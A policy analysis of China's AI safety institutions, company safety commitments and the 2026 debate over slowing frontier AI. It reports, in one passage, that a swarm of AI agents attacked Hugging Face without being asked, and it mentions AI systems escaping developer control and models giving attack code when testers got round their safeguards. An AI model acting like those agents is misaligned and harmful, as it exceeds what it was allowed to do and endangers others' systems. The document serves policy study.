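Since February 2025, some of the Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements have also represented their country abroad through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other states. CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry and a member of CnAISDA, has persuaded most of China's large AI developers to sign a list of safety commitments.

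### How the association came about

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Chinese experts soon wanted one too, partly so that China could be considered for the international network that Sheehan describes. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, in reply to comments by Max Tegmark. In July the Party leadership promised a system for supervising AI safety. The official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy but not extreme risks, though some people took the promise as a sign that the leadership might now support an institute.

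Several groups tried to become that institute. Bodies with similar names opened in Shanghai in July and Beijing in September, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. When the international network first met in San Francisco that November, China was not among its ten members, though experts from Chinese institutions attended some of the meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Observers wondered whether China's bureaucracy had been too slow, the organisers had wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials had feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

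By settling on a coalition, the government avoided choosing a single organisation. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao presented the new association on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. China's official delegation, led by a vice premier, kept a low profile at the summit, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Concordia AI noted soon afterwards that the association claimed government backing but no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it.

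### Members and sponsors

The association has eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (which Yao leads), CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

CCID is the unexpected member, because it had played little part in international talks on AI. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or that the government wanted someone in the group to speak for industrial development.

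Yao is the most outspoken of the association's leading figures. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan brings links to the State Council. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also appear on the association's website. Fu Ying, who had done the most to explain the association to foreigners, did not appear there when Singer and colleagues examined it. In a newspaper article at the time of the launch, she defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She accepted that such models might be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find faults.

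Fu wrote that the government had supported the association's creation but did not name a ministry. Sheehan and others have heard privately that the association, though not formally part of the government, comes under the NDRC, the economic planning agency. Two public facts fit this account. An NDRC official has confirmed that the government backs the association, according to AI Frontiers, and the head of an NDRC centre spoke at its main event in July 2025. Experts' advice could reach several ministries at once through this tie, but the NDRC's task is to spread AI through the economy, so it is unlikely to welcome much advice to hold development back.

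The association's founding document makes six proposals. They include making the United Nations the centre of AI governance, having the safety institutes exchange their methods, reaching scientific agreement on red lines, and helping developing countries. In the English version, scientists and governments would set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might threaten human survival. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. A threshold is more demanding because someone has to decide in advance what level of danger requires action.

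The word order of the association's name also differs, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home.

### Comparison with the British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body with its own researchers. CnAISDA is structured more like the newer Canadian and French institutes, which also combine existing organisations.

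| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Government body | Coalition of eight existing organisations |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff as of October 2025 |
| Budget | £50 million a year when it was set up | None of its own as of October 2025 |
| Testing | Tests frontier models itself, for example for biological and cyber risks | Members test models separately |
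| Access to models | Through cooperation with developers | No known access of its own |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The staff and budget figures come from Singer and colleagues and from AI Frontiers. The two bodies are formally equal in the last row, but researchers who have tested a model before its release can at least tell the developer and the government what they found. CnAISDA would have to ask one of its members for test results. The CAC, which can require tests before release, is not in the association.

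The contrast is smaller if the work of the association's members is included. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both run tests, and the laboratory has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Chinese testers can also examine those models without asking permission, but not before release, when a bad result would be most useful.

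### What the association has done since Paris

Its largest known event was a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, attended by the Turing Award winners Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson. The association's panels that summer covered technical ways of verifying international agreements and the risks of many AI agents acting together. AI Frontiers, though sceptical about the association's resources, wrote that many in the audience were probably hearing of these ideas for the first time.

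A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure at the same conference. More than 70 people attended, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). They included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India, Singapore, South Korea and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao warned of misuse, loss of control over systems that work alone for long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves. He also described his team's work on automated tests of frontier models. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model", a scale for grading safety capabilities.

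The participants also discussed what AI safety institutes are for, which was evidently still unsettled 17 months after the launch. Afterwards the association said it would continue to work on evaluation, standards and international dialogue. It did not announce a joint test with a foreign institute or an agreement to recognise another country's results.

American policy has made such cooperation harder. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The listing does not forbid conversation, but lawyers may advise American researchers to avoid the academy. Other countries are less constrained. Singapore, for example, has worked with the academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

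### What the companies promised

On 24 December 2024, seven weeks before the Paris launch, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT drafted the text through the alliance, which it largely runs, and CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general. The industry ministry guides the alliance. A former vice minister attended the alliance's February 2026 members' meeting as chair of its strategic committee, alongside a serving ministry official, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

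The first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax, 01.AI, ByteDance's cloud business, and two state telecommunications companies. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not on the first list. Each company made six commitments:

1. It will appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, define "realistic" risk baselines, take suitable precautions with open-source releases, and manage risk throughout a model's life.
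2. It will have specialists attack its models to look for weaknesses before every release or update. With large models, they will concentrate on general reasoning and on performance in fields such as health care, finance and law.
3. It will protect its training data from deliberate contamination, encrypt customers' data and control who can see it.
4. It will monitor the hardware and software that its systems run on, test them against intruders and prepare a response to security incidents.
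5. It will tell the public about its safety measures and about what its models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose.
6. It will study the safety of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including their "uncontrollable elements", and publish the results.

Most of this is good practice for any large software company. The second commitment is mainly about whether a model gives reliable answers to doctors and bankers, and none of the six mentions biological weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks. The sixth, which promises research, is the main one that covers frontier risks.

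The July 2025 revision, which 汪 reproduces in full, has seven commitments. The new one commits companies to international cooperation, public education and helping to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI. The sixth now requires companies to assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. The revision strengthened the text on misuse but weakened the text on loss of control by removing the sentence about uncontrollable elements in agents.

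### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. 01.AI and MiniMax joined in Paris in February 2025, so at least three companies have signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) concludes from shared wording that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. He sees a pattern in which China produces its own version of an international idea because policies with Chinese roots last longer in its system.

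| Chinese commitment (2024) | Nearest Seoul commitment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety team, risk baselines, lifelong risk management | Internal responsibility for safety, risk assessment, thresholds for intolerable risk | The Chinese text covers open-source releases but does not say what happens when a model exceeds a baseline |
| 2. Testing before release or update | Testing before release and, where appropriate, during training | Seoul concentrates on severe harm, the Chinese text on reliability |
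| 3. Data protection | No close equivalent | Only the Chinese text deals with contaminated data and customers' privacy |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased model weights against theft | The Chinese text covers the whole system in use |
| 5. Disclosure of measures, abilities and limits | Publication of a safety framework, and reports on abilities and limits | Seoul signatories have to publish their thresholds |
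| 6. Research on frontier safety | Research on risks to society | Very similar, and both promise to use AI on major social problems |
| None | No development or deployment if the company cannot reduce the risk enough | The Chinese text has no such promise |

The last row matters most for a slowdown. Suppose a company finds during training that its model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and its engineers cannot remove the ability. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Seoul signatories have promised to stop in such a case. A company that had signed only the Chinese text would have to run tests, tell the public about the risk and keep its safety team at work, but it could release the model without breaking any specific promise.

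Singer suggests that Beijing might see red lines as too restrictive when it wants to show companies that its crackdown on the technology industry is over. That is plausible, but it does not explain why Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax accepted the stricter clause. They may have wanted foreign customers' trust, or judged that none of their models would come near a threshold for years. The three companies have promised in writing to stop work on a model under certain conditions, and the government does not seem to have objected.

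### Have the companies kept their promises?

The Chinese commitments carry no penalties and rely on disclosure. CAICT asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as examples and encouraged them to explain how they evaluate risks. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under each of the six headings, and CAICT runs a website for the disclosures. The commitments had 22 signatories by the time of CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance.

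That report includes some examples supplied by the signatories themselves. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risks, Alibaba set requirements for privacy, content and model safety throughout a product's life, and both Alibaba and Tencent created governance bodies. These are real steps towards the first commitment, but they are also the easiest to take, since a company can set up a committee without changing a model.

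CAICT's tests are more informative. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, three companies that had signed the commitments eleven months earlier. It rated nine models as medium risk and two as high risk. Concordia AI reported that testers without expert knowledge obtained working code in 32.7% of their attempts to get attack software. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get round their safeguards.

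These results do not prove that any company broke its commitments, because the commitments set no score that a model must reach. A developer could find the same weakness in its own tests, disclose it in general terms and still release the model. The results do show how little the commitments guarantee about the released model. To its credit, CAICT published results that reflected badly on companies whose cooperation it needs.

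Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because each signatory agreed to publish a framework with thresholds. No Chinese signatory had complied by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Z.AI's later framework with Concordia AI is the closest any of these companies has come, but it gives general guidance for the industry, which is weaker than a policy specifying when the company's own managers must stop.

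AI Frontiers also pointed out that DeepSeek was missing from the July 2025 version. According to 汪, people from CAICT, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CCID and other organisations presented that version, and CAICT planned to implement it with the existing signatories. A company's absence from the presentation is therefore poor evidence that it had withdrawn.

### Zeng Yi's institutes

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which opened in September 2024 and acts as a safety institute for the city. He had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide about a national network with almost the same name as the later China AI Safety and Development Association. The association's founders listed Zeng among their experts but did not include Beijing-AISI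 as a member. Nobody has explained why, but his institute may have lost the contest to represent the country, or the founders may have thought that a city body did not belong in a national coalition.

Zeng has influence abroad independently of the association. He has briefed the UN Security Council, served on the UN's advisory body on AI and advised on the international scientific report. He also signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In China, he sits on the science ministry's AI governance committee.

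In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, released *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Zeng led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and its listed contributors come from Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and from universities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. Besides the emergency halt to experiments that Concordia AI described in its newsletter, the report proposes a system centred on the United Nations and joint restrictions on AI in weapons of mass destruction and missiles. It objects that only a few countries take part in cross-border tests of frontier models. It also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking, an argument close to the Chinese government's own.

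It is uncertain how much the Cambridge side shaped the text. The writing group consisted of people from Zeng's institutes, a university of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself, and did not include Ó hÉigeartaigh. Still, a foreign co-leader must at least have been willing to put his name to the result, and the report places a proposal to halt experiments before the CAC, China's AI regulator, by a more direct route than CnAISDA appears to have. It is unclear whether anyone senior at the CAC read the proposal. Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

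### A diplomatic platform or a way into government?

AI Frontiers called CnAISDA an "engagement platform", and the facts at its launch support this description. The association had no staff or budget, its website was only in English, and its organisers introduced it in Paris. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supported it mainly to secure a place in international discussions. If so, Beijing gained a representative abroad without imposing any requirements on Chinese developers.

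Singer and colleagues also offer a more hopeful interpretation, that the association gives worried experts a more official standing and so makes them more likely to be heard in China. They point to the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, two months after the association's launch. The official summary of the session included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

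The dates give this case little support. China's revised national emergency plan, which lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, came out on 25 February 2025, two weeks after the Paris event, so its drafters had almost certainly finished before the event. The Party leadership had promised a supervision system the previous summer. Yao, Xue and others may well have influenced these decisions, but they would have done so through the positions they already held.

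The company commitments have a better chance of changing domestic rules, because there is a precedent. In 2019 the industry alliance drafted a "self-discipline" pledge on AI ethics, available in English through New America's *Translation*. Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes partly to that pledge and the alliance's related recommendations. A similar process may be starting now, as CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks. The standard covers company organisation, procedures and prevention, much like the first safety commitment. It would be easier to enforce than a promise, since a regulator can refer to a standard in a binding rule.

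The concerns that reach the ministries this way will depend on what CAICT considers urgent. In November 2025 it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon, and its tests concentrated on models that write attack code. CAICT belongs to the ministry that helps write the rules, whereas Yao, who worries most about loss of control, works at a university. In advising the government, CAICT is therefore likely to favour limits on cyber misuse over the kind of halt that Zhipu accepted in Seoul.

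## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the Chinese experts' answers

In 2026, people at American AI companies proposed a coordinated slowdown, which went beyond the halt that Zhipu had accepted in Seoul. China's government and several prominent Chinese experts rejected the idea, although they share many of the worries behind it.

### From an option to pause to a speed limit

In *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It thought a laboratory stopping alone would achieve little, because competitors would overtake it. A pause would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries and be effectively verified, according to the summary in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely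 automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that a few days later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief researcher, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up.

In July, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Inc. Russia, a business site relaying TechCrunch, they asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

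On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress now for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

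He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

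Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make each one safe. For the third step, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he modelled on the American–Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms.

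Under the proposal, a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Amodei therefore supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) attributes to Amodei the view that the American lead also limits how far companies in democracies can slow down without China.

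On 30 November, Amodei proposed an American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

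If a company finished such a model in January, its engineers could test it but could not let it design experiments for its successor until March or April. They could still design those experiments themselves or with an older model. The rule would weaken the loop in which each model helps build the next, without stopping research.

Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety research. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted Washington to keep its export controls while seeking agreements with China.

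Altman published an essay on the same day, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He too was uneasy about the speed of progress. Free Press Journal reports that he said OpenAI had slowed its internal development in recent months, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

By the time Chinese experts discussed a "slowdown" in December, the word could mean a mechanism for emergencies, a voluntary delay by one company, an American law, or an international agreement, the only one of the four that would require anything of China.

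### Beijing's answer

China's Foreign Ministry, which had complained of "fearmongering", also said that AI development was a general trend that nobody could stop, and that countries should cooperate on the risks rather than hold the technology back. RBC-Ukraine reported the statement in *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, citing NBC News.

State media focused on American motives. China Daily wrote that the companies wanted to "blunt China's AI advance", obtain favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. It compared their alliance to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The Global Times accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry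 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation is a fair criticism of Amodei's second step, in which democracies would write the rules among themselves, but a less fair one of the whole plan, because the third step depends on China's participation.

Chinese leaders had acknowledged the danger before Amodei's essay. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that in June Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Dalian of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance did not keep pace. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, came out on 14 September, only two days after Amodei's essay, so its drafters had almost certainly reached this view on their own. Tom's Hardware also reports that China's standards administration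 and the CAC want AI development monitored because it may go beyond human control.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risk during the same weeks. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that he addressed some of the existential dangers and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy. In her view, Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

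That position is coherent if regulators can identify and control dangerous systems in time. Li wanted governance to keep pace with technology, which can happen if regulators work faster or developers work more slowly. Beijing has chosen faster regulation. That choice becomes harder to defend if AI systems start to speed up their own development, because officials would have less time to respond to each new model.

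### Fudan's criticism of Anthropic

Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published their analysis on 17 June, less than two weeks after Anthropic's report. They examined the idea of a pause in more detail than the state newspapers did in September and anticipated most of the later Chinese objections.

They pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, three days before its report. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. The data it presented as evidence of danger, such as its claim that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, could also impress investors. Five days after the report, Anthropic released two powerful new models.

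The researchers also doubted that anyone could verify a pause and thought no major state would willingly restrict its abilities. They noted Anthropic's work for American intelligence and cited a Financial Times report that its engineers were helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. A company that does such work is poorly placed to ask China for trust, even if its warning about AI is correct.

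Fudan University's researchers overstate Anthropic's proposal in places. Their title refers to a call for a pause, but in the sentence they quote, Anthropic asks for the option to pause. They also criticise Anthropic for expressing only a vague willingness to slow down. That criticism was reasonable in June but less so after the training delay in November.

Much of their case comes from Americans. They cite the researcher Gary Marcus, who thought Anthropic had presented better programming tools as self-improvement, and David Sacks, a Trump adviser who accused the company of trying to suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Since some Americans are also sceptical of a pause, a Chinese scholar could find respectable arguments against one without guidance from the government.

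### The Hong Kong forum

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore hosted the forum on 2 December, two days after the new essays by Amodei and Altman appeared. Xie, writing for Xinhua, covered the hosts' speeches but did not mention the argument over a slowdown. The experts' remarks below come from the South China Morning Post, as relayed by Free Press Journal and DonanımHaber.

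Gao Wen put development first and did not want regulators to curb progress because of any single worry, but he would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. An AI system that designs its successor could give it different goals, so Gao's restriction might cover the systems that worry Amodei most. But like Concordia AI's red lines, his restriction would depend on first finding a dangerous ability, whereas Amodei's waiting period would apply to every much stronger model.

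Xue Lan, who moderated the session, raised a problem for Gao's approach, warning that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If so, a fixed waiting period would at least give testers time to examine the model, though Xue did not draw that conclusion. He said recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but he preferred continuous attention to models' behaviour over slower development.

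Gong Ke wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also called for mandatory incident reporting, which would supply some of the evidence he wanted.

The comparison with aviation supports both sides. As Gong points out, regulators do not tell Boeing how quickly to design its next aircraft. But an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. In March 2019, after two crashes, China's aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before any other major regulator did. A waiting period for new AI models resembles certification more than a limit on the pace of aircraft design.

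None of the three endorsed a slowdown in the reported remarks, but they were senior figures on a public panel and may not represent wider Chinese opinion. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed the Venice statement, which supports conditional halts but differs from Amodei's proposal. Other Chinese scientists share Amodei's view of the problem but don't discuss his solution. Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* reports that Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, said in November that AI was changing so quickly that finding and fixing weaknesses in finished systems was becoming inadequate. He wanted developers to build in safety from the start.

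### Is self-improvement too distant to justify slowing down?

Doubts that AGI is near, like those Lu Chuanying expressed at the Brookings webinar, make a slowdown seem premature. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of expert views, Matt Sheehan says that Americans fit each new development into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders look at the same evidence without assuming where it leads. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden acceleration in software.

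Qian suggests that each country's resources influence its expectations. China has a strong robotics industry but too few advanced chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. According to a separate Inc. Russia report citing the South China Morning Post, Chinese companies used most of their computing power to serve customers, while OpenAI and others devoted huge amounts to research on the next generation. From Lin's position, an explosion of AI research by AI would look like something that would happen in other companies' data centres.

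This reason weakened during 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say AGI is their goal, and some other Chinese developers have told investors they are pursuing self-improvement. The panellists in Hong Kong reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with self-improvement.

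Everyone in the debate can accept that AI does not yet improve itself without any human involvement, and Amodei says so himself. They disagree about how early to act, and the answer depends on how much warning there would be.

A takeoff elsewhere could endanger China even if China is far from one itself. An American system that escaped its developer's control could reach Chinese computers within minutes. If American laboratories are likely to reach a takeoff first, Chinese experts have a reason to want them to slow down.

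### Export controls and the American lead

The objection about export controls is more serious because it concerns the terms of the deal. The United States introduced sweeping controls in October 2022, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says they were meant to slow China's progress. In a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official who reads that paper alongside Amodei's essays could reasonably conclude that Amodei wants both countries to slow down and China to stay behind.

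Amodei can reply that the controls are what make a slowdown feasible. If American companies slowed down while Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they wanted, the American lead would disappear, and no American government would accept that. This argument is coherent as advice to Washington but gives Beijing little reason to agree. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci accepts that the controls may be justified but doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

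Both governments could in principle discuss chips and the pace of AI development together. For example, China might accept checks on its largest training runs in return for access to better chips. Gao and Gong did not say in their reported remarks what terms they would accept, though stating such terms would make the Chinese critics' position clearer. The chip controls can also change. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in late 2025, and Beijing may then have held up orders to encourage the use of domestic chips, according to Inc. Russia.

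The objection does not apply to Amodei's proposed American law. That law would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so a Chinese developer would gain from it even if the export controls stayed in place.

### The proposers' commercial interests

Anthropic would benefit if regulation held back its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares. By the time of his second essay, it had listed on the stock market and had released its latest frontier models earlier that month, according to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site citing CNBC. Rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow would also protect the existing leaders. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made this criticism of the November proposal.

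Chinese competition gives the Americans another motive. Tom's Hardware reports that many customers have moved to cheaper Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. After Kimi K3's release, Dean Ball, who leads strategic foresight at OpenAI, said that such releases could undermine the leading laboratories' business. Altman has conceded that some people may be using real risks, consciously or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies. Both remarks come from Inc. Russia's summary of TechCrunch.

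However, a warning can be true even if the people giving it have a motive. Xue Lan, who has no shares in Anthropic, also says that self-improvement has begun. Some of the Americans' actions also risked their companies' competitive position. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that wanted only publicity could have published the essay and kept to its training schedule.

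Gong's alternative has the same weakness. If market forces set the pace, companies that profit from speed will have a large influence on it, and Chinese developers have investors too. Embedded evaluators address commercial bias better than comparing motives does, because they can report on what a company does. Six researchers from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

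### How would anyone check?

The Fudan researchers argue that inspectors could find missile silos but could not easily see what happens inside a private data centre, so companies could announce a slowdown and continue in secret. American developers are also moving work onto classified military networks, where foreign inspectors would never be welcome. Anthropic itself accepted that verification would be harder than in nuclear arms control.

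The New Indian Express illustrates the difficulty by comparison with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests because other countries could not detect them reliably from a distance. Later strategic arms agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count, but satellites cannot measure how quickly AI is improving itself. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

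The Fudan researchers add that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also work on AI. This point is less convincing for frontier models, because Lin's remarks about computing power suggest that very few organisations can afford the largest training runs, and a pause would need to cover only those runs. But smaller groups can discover better methods, which could let someone build a dangerous model with fewer chips.

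They expect AI to pass through several generations while diplomats negotiate, so a treaty would be out of date when it took effect. That could happen to a rule about a particular model or ability, but a rule requiring a waiting period would stay current longer because it would apply to each new generation. Governments could also agree on it before they knew what the next model could do.

Some of the missing tools may be on the way. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November showing how its models' perplexity had improved over time, and suggested that developers use this as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Regulators could compare the figures from successive models to see whether progress was speeding up. But OpenAI produces the figures itself, and they describe only one stage of training.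 Someone would have to check that it had reported every model and used the same text each time.

Embedded evaluators could do that, but China would have to let someone inside its developers. Beijing would not accept American inspectors, and Washington would probably distrust Chinese ones. The difficulty of verification is therefore a strong objection to an international slowdown today. It is a reason to develop inspection methods, as the IDAIS scientists requested in 2024, but it does not show that a verified slowdown would be undesirable.

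### What would a pause do to a follower?

China Daily suggested that the Americans wanted to use a slowdown to regroup and widen their lead over China. A related worry is that a joint pause would keep China in second place.

Suppose an American developer is four months of progress ahead of a Chinese one, and they consider a six-month pause. A month of progress is the improvement a developer makes in a month at ordinary speed. These figures are hypothetical. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

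| Speed when not pausing | Gap after six months if neither pauses | If both pause | If only the American pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at ordinary speed | American ahead by 4 months | American ahead by 4 months | Chinese ahead by 2 months |
| Chinese developer 1.5 times as fast | American ahead by 1 month | American ahead by 4 months | Chinese ahead by 5 months |
| American developer twice as fast | American ahead by 10 months | American ahead by 4 months | Chinese ahead by 2 months |

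A joint pause does not hurt the Chinese developer's relative position, since it would also have been four months behind if both had kept working at ordinary speed. If only the American developer pauses for six months, the Chinese one catches up after four and pulls ahead in the last two, which is why American companies are reluctant to pause alone.

The complaint that a joint pause would freeze the Chinese developer's lag is justified if that developer is catching up. If its lag would otherwise shrink from four months to one, the pause would deprive it of three months of relative progress. But if the American developer is accelerating, perhaps because its AI is helping with the research, the pause protects the Chinese developer by keeping the gap at four months when it would otherwise grow to ten.

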